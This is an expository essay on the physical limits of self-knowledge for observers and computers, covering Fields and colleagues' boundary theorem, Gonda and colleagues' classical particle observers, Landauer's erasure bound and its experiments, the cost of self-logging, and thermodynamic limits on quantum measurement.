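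Rössler's talks met with both interest and amusement. *Constructive Complexity and Artificial Reality*, the introduction to a workshop where he spoke, presents endophysics as a proposed new paradigm and remarks that his talk "seemed to absolve Ockham's razor", the principle of preferring simple explanations.

Decades later there is still no agreed theory of observers. Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, find that quantum physicists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists each use their own definition. They propose a minimal observer with internal states, inputs, outputs, a rule for changing state, a rule for choosing an output, a boundary, and a feedback loop through the environment. This definition includes thermostats but excludes electrons. Apart from the boundary and the loop, the proposed observer is Moore's automaton.

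### A system with a boundary

Boundaries are also central to the 2024 theorem of Fields and colleagues, who divide a finite world into a system and its environment. They assume that the two interact weakly, so that most features of each side take no direct part in the interaction. They also assume that the two are not entangled, since otherwise neither would have a state of its own.

The two sides exchange information only through the boundary between them, which the model represents as a row of $N$ qubits. One side sets the qubits and the other reads them, then they swap roles. The boundary is wherever one chooses to divide the whole. It need not be a surface in space, and the two sides can be components of a single machine.

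A reading means nothing without a standard of comparison, such as a metre stick for lengths. The standard has to be a physical thing, known in the theorem as a quantum reference frame. It is in effect a measuring device together with whatever gives its readings meaning. Fields and colleagues estimate that even a simple device for reading $m$ bits needs a number of two-valued parts that grows as $m^2 \log_2 m$. For eight bits, this gives 192.

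According to the theorem, a system cannot use such a device to determine how many parts the device has, how much of the boundary it reads, or its output for every possible input. The system also cannot use it to determine the full input-output behaviour of any other device, whether in the same component, another component, or the environment.

An engineer might try to get round this by adding a monitor. Call the working component $S_1$ and the monitor $S_2$.

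1. There is a boundary between $S_1$ and $S_2$, and the monitor receives only what crosses it.
2. The monitor is now part of the whole, so a complete representation of the whole must also cover the monitor. By the theorem, $S_2$ cannot determine its own workings.
3. A third component, $S_3$, could watch $S_2$. It would have a boundary of its own, and it would add workings of its own that nothing yet represents.

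The system can still receive inputs it cannot predict, however many layers the engineer adds. Fields and colleagues compare this with Gödel's theorem, in which adding axioms never makes arithmetic complete. They allow that learning could bring a system and its environment ever closer to perfect prediction. But in their model, perfect prediction would require the two to share their measuring devices, which would entangle them so that they were no longer two systems.

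The conclusion about self-models comes from a second theorem in Moore's 1956 paper. If a lamp has flashed red and green alternately a thousand times, it could be controlled by a machine with two states or by a larger machine with a counter that turns the lamp blue on the next flash. Any finite set of observations that fits one machine also fits a larger one. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) states that observations can therefore set a lower limit on the number of a system's states but never an upper one.

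Fields and colleagues apply this to a system that experiments on itself. Such a system tests its self-model by comparing the model's predictions with its observations of itself. However many predictions come true, the same observations also fit a larger system with further states that have not yet affected them, so the system cannot establish that its self-model is complete. Fields and colleagues argue that self-models, though they may be useful, can only be heuristic (rules of thumb that work often enough), and that a system can learn them only with help from its environment.

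Svozil likewise distinguishes having a complete self-description, which the recursion theorem allows, from finding one. E. Mark Gold proved that every computable method of inferring rules from behaviour fails to find some computable rule. This limit also applies to external observers, so the difficulty does not come only from being inside the system.

The 2024 paper applies its theorem to immune systems, gene networks and people. For people, it cites studies in which subjects explained their own behaviour with commonly held theories rather than the actual causes. These findings fit the theorem but are weak evidence for it, since people might misjudge their motives for ordinary psychological reasons even if no physical law prevented them from doing better.

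### A computer that reads its own memory

It isn't clear that these assumptions describe a digital computer. The model fits at a single instant, with the processor and its memory treated as two components. If 64 data wires connect them, only 64 bits of the memory's contents can cross at once. Fields and colleagues infer from such a restriction that one system "can determine nothing" about another's measuring devices. That is too strong for a memory chip, because engineers design it so that the processor can read any cell. At 64 bits per read, the processor can go through eight gigabytes in about a billion reads.

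The proof's argument that a device reads too few bits to count its own parts has a similar weakness. Writing down a number takes far fewer bits than there are things to count, and 192, the figure for an eight-bit device, fits into eight bits. The device in the model lacks a way to inspect its parts one after another, since it reads only the boundary. A computer can often inspect at least its stored program this way, because it keeps instructions in memory in the same form as other data.

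A computer can examine its own internals, or in Svozil's terms, open its own box. It can also copy what it finds if it has blank memory to copy into. A program can therefore test some models of itself empirically. For example, if it holds a reference copy of its own code, it can compare the copy with the code in memory, cell by cell. Any altered instruction it finds shows that the model is wrong. The registers change during the comparison, so the program does not read the computer's whole state at one moment.

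Fields and colleagues use Rice's theorem to address the case in which a system has its own program. By this theorem, no general procedure can decide whether the function computed by an arbitrary program has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or all lack it. So a computer with access to all its code may still be unable to determine how it will behave. They apply similar reasoning to programs that edit themselves, where the part that makes the edit cannot, in general, fully determine the effect on the part it edits. This is a good reason for caution about self-modification, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Programmers have proved many programs correct, and a routine that replaces one sorting program with another can rely on such a proof.

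Their neural network example has a further problem. They argue that a network cannot represent whether it is in training or in use, and that sending it a signal would not help because the signal would never vary within either mode. This argument assumes that training involves only the network's connection weights. In back-propagation, the usual method, each training example first runs forward through the same units that the network uses afterwards, so those units could receive one value of the signal in training and another in use.

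The theorem is on firmer ground with the computer's microstate, because adding a monitoring program only adds more electrons to describe.

It also leaves doubt about the bits, because a program can read every address available to it without establishing that there is no other memory. If the program runs in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a larger one, none of those addresses contain the host's own memory, and the host can alter what the program reads at them. This is a practical case of Moore's second theorem. An engineer with access to the host can check for other memory by inspecting it, but the program would have to rely on the engineer's report.

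## Observers built from classical particles

Svozil made it a rule that the player could not copy the sealed box, but whether an observer can copy something should depend on the interactions possible in its world. Gonda and colleagues specify the laws of a small model world, called nomic ("law-like") toy theory, build the observer from the same particles as everything else in it, and work out what that observer can learn. The model is deterministic, and every particle has an exact position and momentum at all times, so anything the observer fails to find out is still a definite fact.

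### The parts of the model

A system consists of one or more particles, each with two variables, a position and a momentum. The variables can be continuous or take a finite number of values. For instance, a particle with three possible positions and three possible momenta has nine states.

Particles interact roughly as masses joined by springs do. After an interaction, each position or momentum is a sum of fixed multiples of the earlier positions and momenta, perhaps plus a constant. The interactions must also preserve the Poisson bracket, a number that classical mechanics assigns to each pair of variables. The bracket is 1 for the position and momentum of the same particle, and 0 for two positions, two momenta, or any two variables of different particles. Two variables are compatible if their bracket is 0, and a set of independent, mutually compatible variables contains at most half as many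 variables as the system has.

To make a measurement, the observer lets a probe interact with the object, and the probe then serves as the observer's memory. The model leaves two things open about the observer:

- Its record may contain nothing, half of its variables (such as the positions of its particles, read like pointers on a dial), or its complete state.
- The ready state of the probe may be unknown, half known (every position is 0, say, but the momenta could be anything), or fully known.

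The observer also knows which interaction takes place, though this knowledge need not be in its record.

An observer learns about the past if its record shows what the object was like just before the interaction, and about the future if the record shows what the object is like just after it. The lamp machine's difficulty doesn't arise here, because the object does not respond to the record. A measurement is repeatable if a second observer who performs it immediately afterwards gets the same result, so that what the first observer learned about the past is still true of the object.

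For each combination, Gonda and colleagues find one of three horizons. A total horizon means that the observer learns nothing. At the middle horizon, which they call knowledge-balance, it can learn any set of compatible variables, and so at most half of them. With no horizon, it can learn the object's exact state. There are 27 combinations, and in the nine where the record contains nothing, the observer naturally learns nothing. The other 18 come out as follows:

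| Observer's record | Probe's starting state | Past | Future | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half its variables | Unknown | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half its variables | Half known | Half | Half | Half |
| Half its variables | Fully known | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Its complete state | Unknown | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Its complete state | Half known | Everything | Everything | Half |
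| Its complete state | Fully known | Everything | Everything | Everything |

### Swapping the object with the probe

Suppose the object has position 3 and momentum 7, written (3, 7), and the probe is at (0, 2). The observer knows none of these numbers. One allowed interaction exchanges the two states:

object (3, 7), probe (0, 2) → object (0, 2), probe (3, 7)

An observer with a complete record now has the object's entire earlier state, without having needed to know anything about the probe. An observer that records only positions gets the object's position, 3, but not the 7.

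The swap erases this information from the object. A second observer who repeated the swap would find 0 and 2, which came from the first probe. The first observer doesn't know the object's present state, because it never knew the probe's state before the swap.

No other interaction helps if the probe's initial state is unknown. Every joint state of object and probe is then possible before the interaction and, because the laws are reversible, after it too. The object could therefore be in any state, whatever the record shows. Gonda and colleagues point out that this holds in any theory with reversible laws, not only in theirs.

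### Measuring with a partly known probe

An ordinary instrument leaves the measured property in place. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, works through a position measurement of this kind. The probe starts at position 0, and the observer doesn't know its momentum. The interaction adds the object's position to the probe's position and subtracts the probe's momentum from the object's momentum. With the same numbers as before:

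object (3, 7), probe (0, 2) → object (3, 5), probe (3, 2)

The probe's position now shows the object's position, and a second probe would show 3 again, so the measurement is repeatable. But the measurement has changed the object's momentum by an amount the observer did not know.

Measuring momentum has the opposite effect, leaving the momentum alone and shifting the position. Suppose the observer measures momentum first, with a probe whose own momentum is 2, and then position, with a probe whose momentum is 4:

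1. The object starts at (3, 7).
2. The first probe records the momentum, 7, and shifts the object to (5, 7).
3. The second probe records the position, 5, and changes the object to (5, 3).

The observer has recorded 5 and 7, the object's exact state between the two measurements, but not the object's initial or current state.

Adding probes never removes the uncertainty. If the observer measured the first probe's momentum in advance to correct for the shift, that would require a third probe, which would shift the first probe's position by an unknown amount and spoil its reading. A fourth probe would do the same to the third.

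### Why a complete record doesn't lift the half-limit

In the earlier paper, the observer could record only half its own variables, so the limit might have come from incomplete self-knowledge. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves wrote there that an observer with direct access to its own complete state would break the limit. The 2026 paper shows that such an observer would break the limit on learning about the past but not the limit on repeatable measurement.

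After the position measurement above, an observer with a complete record has two numbers, 3 and 2. The 2 is its own momentum, so it knows how much it changed the object's momentum. But it doesn't know the object's momentum before or after the change. If the object had started with a momentum of 100, the record would be the same.

Other interactions don't avoid this limit. Suppose an observer could learn both the position $q$ and the momentum $p$ of an object by a repeatable measurement.

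1. Afterwards, the object's position is $q + a$, where $a$ is whatever the probe contributed. A second measurement has to give the same result, so $a$ can depend only on what the observer knew about the probe in advance.
2. From its own variables, the observer must be able to calculate a number $p + b$, where $b$ also depends only on what it knew in advance. Otherwise it could not recover $p$.
3. The object's position and the observer's variables now belong to different systems, so the bracket of $q + a$ and $p + b$ is 0.
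4. Interactions preserve brackets, so the answer must be the same when calculated from the starting variables. That calculation gives $\{q, p\} + \{a, b\}$, which is $1 + \{a, b\}$. So $\{a, b\}$ must be −1.
5. If the probe was only half known, the variables the observer knew were all compatible with one another, and $\{a, b\}$ is 0. This contradicts line 4.

The proof works however much of itself the observer records, because line 2 already allows the observer to use all its own variables. The result depends on how much the observer knew about the probe beforehand, and learning the probe's momentum afterwards does not help.

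If the probe is fully known, $a$ and $b$ can come from incompatible variables, and the contradiction disappears. Gonda and colleagues give an interaction with two probe particles that both start at position 0 with momentum 0. Afterwards their positions are 3 and 7, and the object is still at (3, 7). The traditional claim that classical measurements can be arbitrarily exact assumes a probe of known momentum, as *Epistemic Horizons* points out.

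The half-limit is narrower than it may sound. An observer with a complete record and a half-known probe can get round it by giving up repeatability. In one interaction from the 2026 paper, which Gonda and colleagues say Google's Gemini model suggested, two probe particles start at position 0 with unknown momenta, here 2 and 1:

- The object changes from (3, 7) to (4, 5).
- The first probe particle ends at position 3, the object's old position. Its momentum is still 2, the amount by which the object's momentum fell.
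- The second probe particle ends at position 5, the object's new momentum. Its momentum is still 1, the amount by which the object's position rose.

From these four numbers, the observer can work out the object's exact state before the interaction, since 5 + 2 = 7, and after it, since 3 + 1 = 4. It also knows its own state. This is consistent with Breuer's theorem, because proper inclusion fails once the observer knows the probe's starting positions. But the measurement isn't repeatable, as a second observer would find 4 and 5 for the object's earlier state instead of 3 and 7. The observer also can't choose which state it leaves the object in. Under the half-limit, this observer can therefore know the object's exact state, but it can't learn that state and also leave the object in it.

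### How large the observer must be

An observer that records only half its own variables can still learn everything about a sufficiently small object. In the exact copy above, the object was one particle, with two variables, and the observer was two particles, with four. The observer's two positions had just enough room for the object's position and momentum.

In general, an observer with $4n$ variables that records $2n$ of them can learn the full state of any object with up to $2n$ variables, but not of a larger one. It cannot determine its own full state, because its record covers only half of its $4n$ variables.

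When the particles' variables have finitely many values, the counting argument applies again. When the variables are continuous, whether an observer can record its own complete state depends on the model's laws. Combining several variables into one by interleaving their digits would avoid the size condition, but no interaction made only of sums and multiples can interleave digits.

A related size rule holds without the restriction to sums and multiples. *Limitations on Cloning in Classical Mechanics* (2010) proves that when machinery copies a system's state onto blank material, the machinery must have at least as many variables as the system. The machinery and blank material together are therefore at least twice the size of the system, the same ratio as in the two-particle observer.

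### Spekkens's toy theory and the earlier model

The half-limit was originally a postulate. In 2004 the physicist Robert Spekkens devised a toy theory to support the idea that a quantum state describes someone's incomplete knowledge and not reality itself. His paper *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* bases the theory on the knowledge balance principle, under which an observer who knows as much as possible can answer exactly half the questions needed to determine a system's state.

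The simplest system in Spekkens's theory has four possible states, so the answers to two yes-or-no questions identify its state. The observer can know at most one of those answers. For instance, it can know that the system is in state 1 or 2, but not which. Four states form six such pairs, and Spekkens matches these with six standard states of a qubit. The rule applies both to a system as a whole and to each of its parts, so for $N$ of these simple systems the observer can know at most $N$ of the $2N$ answers.

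This restriction alone reproduces many features of quantum theory, including interference, teleportation and the impossibility of copying an unknown state. It does not reproduce the Kochen–Specker theorem or the violation of Bell inequalities by separated quantum systems, whose correlations no local hidden properties could produce. Spekkens concludes that neither his theory nor any simple modification of it can yield quantum theory.

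Spekkens's *Quasi-quantization* (2014) restates the restriction in terms of classical mechanics, so that it also covers continuous variables. In this form, an observer can know two variables together only if their Poisson bracket is zero. But the theory includes no physical observer, so it doesn't explain what would stop someone from learning more. *Epistemic Horizons* adds a physical observer and derives the same restriction from the observer's interactions.

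The derivation still requires an assumption about the observer's initial ignorance. In repeatable measurements, the observer learns nothing about the object from an unknown probe, half from a half-known probe, and potentially everything from a fully known one. The model thus shows how ignorance about a probe carries over to the object, but doesn't explain why observers would start with half-known probes. Gonda and colleagues acknowledge that the limit depends on this assumption.

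In the 2024 paper, they argued that an observer could obtain a half-known probe by measuring its own position and proceeding only if the result was 0. They have since withdrawn this argument. With many particles, the required result would almost never occur. Worse, an interaction that depends on the position of one of its participants can violate the model's laws. They note that *Toys can't play* (2022), an earlier attempt to include physical agents in Spekkens's theory, reached a similar conclusion.

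No process in the model can take a probe from an unknown state to a known one, so the ready state has to come from outside the model. Gonda and colleagues suggest that the universe may have started in a low-entropy state, or that organisms may rely on a steady source such as sunlight. Either way, the observer's knowledge is conditional on the probe having started in the state the observer assumed.

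### How much depends on the chosen laws

The model has a single observer, which doesn't choose its own measurements. Its background knowledge takes up no space in its memory, although a real observer would have to store that knowledge somewhere. Gonda and colleagues see no straightforward way to extend the results to quantum theory, where physicists disagree about what the complete state of a system is.

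Despite the restriction to sums and multiples, Gonda and colleagues note that the same equations describe small deviations from any motion in classical mechanics, whatever the forces. This doesn't establish the same limits for large deviations.

With a fully known probe, copying is possible under more general laws too. *A Physical Perspective on Classical Cloning* (2018) constructs interactions that copy a classical state and proposes an experiment with nonlinear optics. According to *Phase spaces that cannot be cloned in classical mechanics* (2023), copying works when the variables are ordinary positions and momenta, but classical mechanics also allows sets of states that no process can copy, even with a fully known probe.

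The particle observer's limit comes from a particular law, the rule that interactions preserve the Poisson bracket. Bits are not bound by this rule. Suppose the object is two bits and the probe is four bits, two blank and two unknown. Two controlled-NOT gates copy the object's bits into the blank ones and leave the object unchanged. This is a repeatable measurement of the object's complete state with a half-known probe, which the particle observer cannot make. The particle observer's limit is not due to a lack of room, since it holds even when each variable has only finitely many values and the record has more than enough space. It also doesn't depend on anything acting to defeat a forecast, the way the lamp machine does.

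The rule doesn't stop a computer from copying its bits. Charges on different capacitors are compatible variables, like the positions of different particles, so the computer can read all of them without exceeding the half-limit. It could not also learn the variables paired with those charges in the same repeatable measurement, and those variables are part of its microstate.

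## The energy and memory cost of keeping records of oneself

The particle observer needed a probe in a known state, but no process in its model could provide one. Real machines can reset used memory to a known blank state, but doing so releases at least a certain amount of heat. Most physicists use this minimum to explain why someone who tracks the molecules of a gas can't use that knowledge to get unlimited work from the gas.

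### Szilard's engine

In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that watches the molecules in two chambers of gas and works a door between them. The demon lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, making one chamber hot and the other cold. The temperature difference can drive an engine. This would break the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy does not decrease on average.

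In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a single bit. His engine is a box at temperature $T$ with one molecule in it:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box, so that the molecule is in either the left half or the right half.
2. Find out which half it is in, and record the answer in a one-bit memory.
3. Use the partition as a piston and let the molecule push it into the empty half. The molecule draws heat from the walls as it pushes, and the work it does is $\int_{V/2}^{V} (kT/v)\,dv = kT \ln 2$, where $V$ is the volume of the box and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant.
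4. Remove the partition, which gives the molecule the whole box again.

The engine needs the record at line 3 because the load has to be on the correct side of the piston. One bit of information about the molecule thus lets the engine extract $kT \ln 2$ of work from the surrounding heat (*Feedback traps for virtual potentials*, 2016). Nothing so far seems to prevent the engine from repeating the cycle forever.

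Szilard, and later Léon Brillouin, thought that the measurement at line 2 must use at least as much energy as the engine produces. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) describes how support for this explanation declined. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, who was studying the minimum power a computer needs, argued that erasing information releases heat. Charles Bennett, and independently Oliver Penrose, later realized that this explains the demon, because it has to erase its memory before starting another cycle.

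### Why copying can be free and resetting can't

A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 adds $\ln 2$ to a memory's entropy, and resetting it to 0 removes that contribution. The laws of motion never merge two microstates, so the entropy must go elsewhere. If it leaves as heat into surroundings at temperature $T$, the heat is at least $kT \ln 2$. This minimum, called the Landauer bound, is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at 300 kelvin (27 °C). Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that the entropy can also leave in other forms, for example by disordering something nearby.

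Copying a bit into blank memory keeps distinct states distinct. In Szilard's engine, the memory changes from "blank" to "left" or "right" depending on where the molecule is, and a mechanism could reverse this step. Resetting the memory merges two states into one, because both "left" and "right" must become "blank".

| After this step | Memory | Total work gained, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Partition inserted | Blank | 0 |
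| Measurement | Left or right | 0 |
| Expansion | Left or right | $kT \ln 2$ |
| Reset | Blank | 0 |

The heat a reset must release also depends on what else the machine holds. If it has two copies of the same data, it can clear one by subtracting the other from it. This need not release any heat in principle, because the machine could undo the step by adding. Bennett calls it wasteful to use an ordinary reset on data that other data already determines, because the surroundings then gain entropy without a matching decrease in the memory's entropy.

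### Erasing one bit in the laboratory

Jun and colleagues tested the bound on a fluorescent bead 200 nanometres across, floating in water. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located the bead, a computer calculated the force that an energy landscape with two valleys would exert on it, and electrodes applied that force. The two valleys represented the two values of a bit. They were 5 micrometres apart, separated by a ridge $13\,kT$ high. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the ridge, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the ridge again and removed the tilt. The bead ended in the right-hand valley wherever it had started.

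They also ran a control without the tilt, in which the bead ended in either valley at random. For both versions they calculated the work from the bead's path and the forces applied to it, repeated the cycle at different speeds, and extrapolated to an infinitely slow cycle:

- With the tilt, the average work was $0.71 \pm 0.03\,kT$. The bound is $0.69\,kT$.
- Without the tilt, it was $0.05 \pm 0.03\,kT$, which they judged compatible with zero.

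The control also destroys the old value, because the bead's final valley does not depend on its first. A record can therefore be lost without work, and the work in the first version was needed to put the memory in a known state.

The bound applies to the average work over many runs. In single runs the work was sometimes below it, because the random jostling of the water pushed the bead the right way. The figures leave out the camera, the laser and the computer, which dissipated far more energy than the bead did. Leaving them out is reasonable for a test of what the memory requires, but nobody has built an entire device that runs at the bound.

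An earlier test had given a similar number less directly. In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto describe how they and others trapped a silica bead with a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second. The ridge between the two valleys was low enough for the bead to slip back before they had raised it again, so at most about 95 per cent of the erasures succeeded. Counting only runs in which the bead was in the correct valley when the push ended, they extrapolated to $0.72\,kT$. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a complementary test, in which moving charge across a resistor without erasing information dissipated much less than $kT \ln 2$.

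Recent research deals mostly with speed. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating beam. For slow erasures, the work needed above the bound was inversely proportional to the time taken. In very fast ones, the beam had no time to shed heat, so squeezing its two possible positions into one roughly doubled its temperature. This raised the minimum work from $kT \ln 2$ to about $kT$, plus the work needed to move the beam quickly. Using procedures found by a neural network, an erasure lasting about a millisecond took a quarter of the work that a simple procedure needed. *Thermodynamics of Speed and Efficiency with Quantum Feedback* (2026) derives a bound for quantum bits with added terms for speed and for the information used in feedback.

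That second term matters because feedback can make erasure appear to take less energy than it does. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit stored in a similar beam using 22 per cent less energy than the bound. Their controller created the two valleys electronically and switched from one to the other only after the beam had gone slightly past the midpoint. Each late switch took a little energy out of the beam and cooled it. But the controller had to store which valley the beam had come from, and Dago and Bellon conclude that the bound still holds once this memory is included. If the delay were very large, the measured work would fall to zero, and clearing the controller's own bit would take exactly $kT \ln 2$.

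Some memories take less than $kT \ln 2$ of work to erase, as *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports for a bead that stores a bit by sitting in one of two unequal valleys. If the final valley is the wider one, the bead's exact position becomes more uncertain as its bit becomes certain, so less entropy has to leave the memory.

### Disputes over the principle

*Going Round in Circles* (2014) describes an apparent consensus among physicists that information processing and thermodynamics are connected. The philosopher John Norton has argued against Landauer's version of the connection for more than two decades.

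John Earman and John Norton posed a dilemma about Maxwell's demon. If Landauer's principle follows from the second law, it can't be used to show that the demon obeys that law. If it doesn't follow, it needs some other support. Bennett considers this the strongest objection to the principle. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but defends it as a useful explanation of where the demon fails. The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants to prove the second law, but it has little bearing on how much energy self-recording requires, since real computers obey the second law in any case.

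Earman and Norton also designed a demon that seems never to erase anything. Its memory has only two states, L and R, and L doubles as the blank state. If the molecule is on the left, the memory stays at L and the demon follows one routine. If it is on the right, the memory changes to R and the demon follows another routine, which ends by changing R back to L. Each routine starts from a known value, so neither appears to merge two states. Bennett replies that both routines finish by jumping to the same first instruction. After the jump, the machine's state no longer depends on which routine it ran, so the jump has merged two states and dissipates $kT \ln 2$ of energy. This reply seems right, because a mechanical demon's place in its program is part of its physical state, just as its memory is.

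Norton also argues, in Jordan and Manikandan's (2019) summary, that erasure only has to move a memory from one region of its possible states to another, without squeezing those states into a smaller volume. That is true of a procedure designed for one known value, but not of a reset that has to work for both, like the one in the 2014 experiment, which treated the bead the same way wherever it began. Jordan and Manikandan answer that the principle follows from basic statistical physics and agrees with experiment. They add that Szilard's engine could break the second law if erasure dissipated no heat, which is correct, but Earman and Norton's dilemma applies again here.

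Norton (2005) complained that physicists stated Landauer's principle vaguely and justified it with misapplied statistical mechanics. In *Too Good to Be True*, Norton (2026) argues that where the thermodynamics of information succeeds, it only relabels ordinary thermodynamics. Even if he is right, a machine that turns unknown bits into blank ones still has to release heat.

Researchers also disagree about when the machine must dissipate energy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) revives the older view in its title, whereas Barros and colleagues hold that measurement need not dissipate energy but clearing the demon's memory later does. The total over a complete cycle can be the same. The two views differ for a record that is never erased, because on Bennett's view the machine can delay the dissipation for as long as it has blank memory.

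### A machine that logs its own states

Suppose a machine with $n$ bits of working memory copies them into a log after every step. Each entry uses up $n$ blank bits, so $t$ steps use up $nt$.

The machine can keep an exact record of every whole state it has passed through, including the past states of the log itself, using only $n$ bits a step for as long as the blank memory lasts. The log does not have to copy itself at every step, which would double its length each time, because new entries leave old ones unchanged. For example, the log as it stood after step 50 is the first 50 entries of the present log, followed by blank memory.

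A machine that records its own history soon runs out of blank memory. If it has one gigabyte of working memory and takes a billion steps a second, saving its complete state at every step would fill $10^{18}$ bytes every second. If each step changes only one number in memory, the machine can log just that number's address and old value, which takes perhaps 16 bytes. Even then, it fills 80 gigabytes in five seconds. Once the space is full, it must stop logging, obtain more blank memory, or spend energy erasing old entries to reuse their space.

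For a deterministic machine, most of such a log is redundant, because the starting state and any later inputs determine all the rest. Bennett used this in 1973 to show how a computer could avoid erasure. Take a program that halves a number three times and drops the remainder each time. It turns 13 into 6, then 3, then 1. Since it also turns 12 into 1, it merges states and has to release heat. The reversible version works as follows:

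1. Halve the number three times, and write each remainder on a blank history tape. The number is now 1 and the tape holds 1, 0, 1.
2. Copy the answer, 1, into a separate blank register.
3. Run the program backwards. Double the number and add the last remainder on the tape, which gives $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, then $2 \times 3 + 0 = 6$, then $2 \times 6 + 1 = 13$. Each step returns one place on the tape to blank.

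At the end the machine holds the input, the answer and a blank tape. No step merged two states, so the machine can release arbitrarily little heat if it runs slowly enough. Bennett reports that any deterministic computation can be made reversible in this way if it saves its input, without needing much more time or memory.

The machine saves heat by giving up its record of what it did. After line 3 no entry shows that it ever held a 6. It can recompute this from the 13, but if the history had included sensor readings, running the machine backwards would not clear them without also undoing the sensor's interaction with whatever it had measured. To keep its history, a system has to copy it somewhere, and the copy uses up blank memory that this method can't recover.

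### Eighty gigabytes and one gram of silicon

The minimum heat is tiny for a record of logical states. Take 80 gigabytes, the size of an AI model with 40 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. That is $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ bits, and erasing them at room temperature costs at least

$$6.4 \times 10^{11} \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9} \text{ joules}.$$

The same energy would lift a one-milligram grain of sand by about a fifth of a millimetre. Real hardware uses much more. Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies in 2014 at around $1{,}000\,kT$, at which switching every bit once takes only about three millionths of a joule. The one-gigabyte machine that copied its entire memory a billion times a second would have to release only about 0.02 watts of heat to erase its log as fast as it wrote it. It would run out of storage long before heat became a problem.

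A record of the microstate is another matter. One gram of silicon has a measured entropy of about 0.67 joules per kelvin at room temperature, a figure that comes from adding up the heat needed to warm it from near absolute zero, with each contribution divided by the temperature at which it enters. Dividing by $k \ln 2$ turns this into bits:

$$\frac{0.67}{1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 0.693} \approx 7 \times 10^{22}.$$

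This is the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the silicon's exact microstate. Erasing a record of that length would release at least $300 \times 0.67 \approx 200$ joules, which would warm a quarter of a cup of water by about one degree, so erasure is not an obstacle either.

The obstacle is storing the record, which for one gram of silicon would fill about 110 billion stores of 80 gigabytes. The gram contains about $2 \times 10^{22}$ atoms, so the record needs more than three bits per atom. Even a memory that stored one bit in each atom would have to weigh over three grams to hold the gram's microstate, and that memory would have a microstate of its own. The eight-bit machine could record itself by keeping half its memory blank, but the silicon has no such spare capacity, because its measured entropy already counts only the states it could be in at room temperature. This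 conclusion does not depend on Landauer's principle, so Norton's objections do not affect it.

### Blank memory as fuel

Szilard's engine can be seen as using blank memory as fuel. Each cycle turns one blank bit into a random one and produces $kT \ln 2$ of work. With 80 gigabytes of blank memory, it could run for $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ cycles and lift the grain of sand. Erasing the memory afterward takes at least as much work as the engine produced, and moves the entropy to the surroundings.

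Records depend on blank memory, which also helps explain why they are of the past. The controlled-NOT gates that copy 101 into a blank memory, turning 101000 into 101101, also turn 101101 back into 101000. If someone knew in advance that a memory would be blank after the gates acted, they could read it beforehand and learn what the data would be at the end. But people normally have memory that they know was blank earlier, and hardly ever memory that they know will become blank without anyone resetting it.

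Bennett's reversible machine is an exception because its tape can hold a record of the future. Just before the machine runs backwards, the tape holds 1, 0, 1, which shows that the number will become 3, then 6, then 13. But we can rely on the tape to end blank only because it started blank, so this record depends on a ready state in the past. Ready states may go back to the low entropy of the early universe, as Gonda and colleagues suggested for their particle observer.

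### Which quantum measurements thermodynamics allows

A perfectly blank quantum memory is harder to obtain than a blank bit. In *The thermodynamic trilemma of efficient measurements*, Mohammady and Buscemi (2025) apply the laws of thermodynamics to quantum measurement by treating the object, the measuring apparatus and the memory as one closed system that can exchange work but not heat with its surroundings. The second law then requires that the system's total entropy never decrease.

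The second law alone does not rule out any quantum measurement, although it rules out some ways of carrying one out. The third law is stricter because it prevents any finite process from cooling a system to absolute zero, so the apparatus never starts in a single definite quantum state. For example, a qubit whose upper state lies $10\,kT$ above its lower one is in the upper state about 5 times in 100,000.

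Physicists call a quantum state pure if nothing remains unknown about which state it is. Textbook measurements leave a pure object pure, whatever the result. Mohammady and Buscemi prove that a measurement can't do this while obeying both laws, if it consists of an interaction followed by a separate readout of the apparatus:

1. Under the third law, the apparatus has some chance of starting in any of its possible states. If different starting states affected the object differently, the object would end up in a mixture. To keep the object pure, the effect has to be the same whatever state the apparatus started in.
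2. Under the second law, the interaction can't reduce the entropy of any joint state of object and apparatus. In particular, it has to leave the completely random state as it is, because every other state has lower entropy.
3. Together, these two requirements make the probability of each result the same for every state of the object, so the measurement reveals nothing about it.

Some measurements that keep the object pure become possible if interaction and readout are treated as a single indivisible process, because the second law then applies only to the whole. These measurements are all "unsharp", meaning that every result has some chance of occurring whatever the object's state. Textbook measurements, in which a given result is certain for some states and never occurs for others, remain impossible. The proof covers systems with finitely many distinguishable states and assumes that a measurement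 can be isolated from outside heat.

The particle observer could learn everything because its probe's state was fully known. If the probe is a quantum system, the third law therefore makes such a state an idealisation. Ordinary digital memory can work without a fully known state because a logical 0 covers a vast number of microstates, any of which counts as blank, and a high enough barrier keeps the bit from flipping for years.

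## Quantum systems that copy or measure themselves

A system could not make a spare copy of an arbitrary quantum state it was in, even with a perfectly blank quantum memory. Dennis Dieks, and independently William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, published this result, the no-cloning theorem, in 1982. Adami (2020) traces it to the linearity of quantum mechanics. Linearity means that a process acting on a superposition produces the same superposition of the results it would produce from each part alone.

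### The no-cloning theorem

Suppose a machine could copy any state of one qubit into a second qubit that starts at 0.

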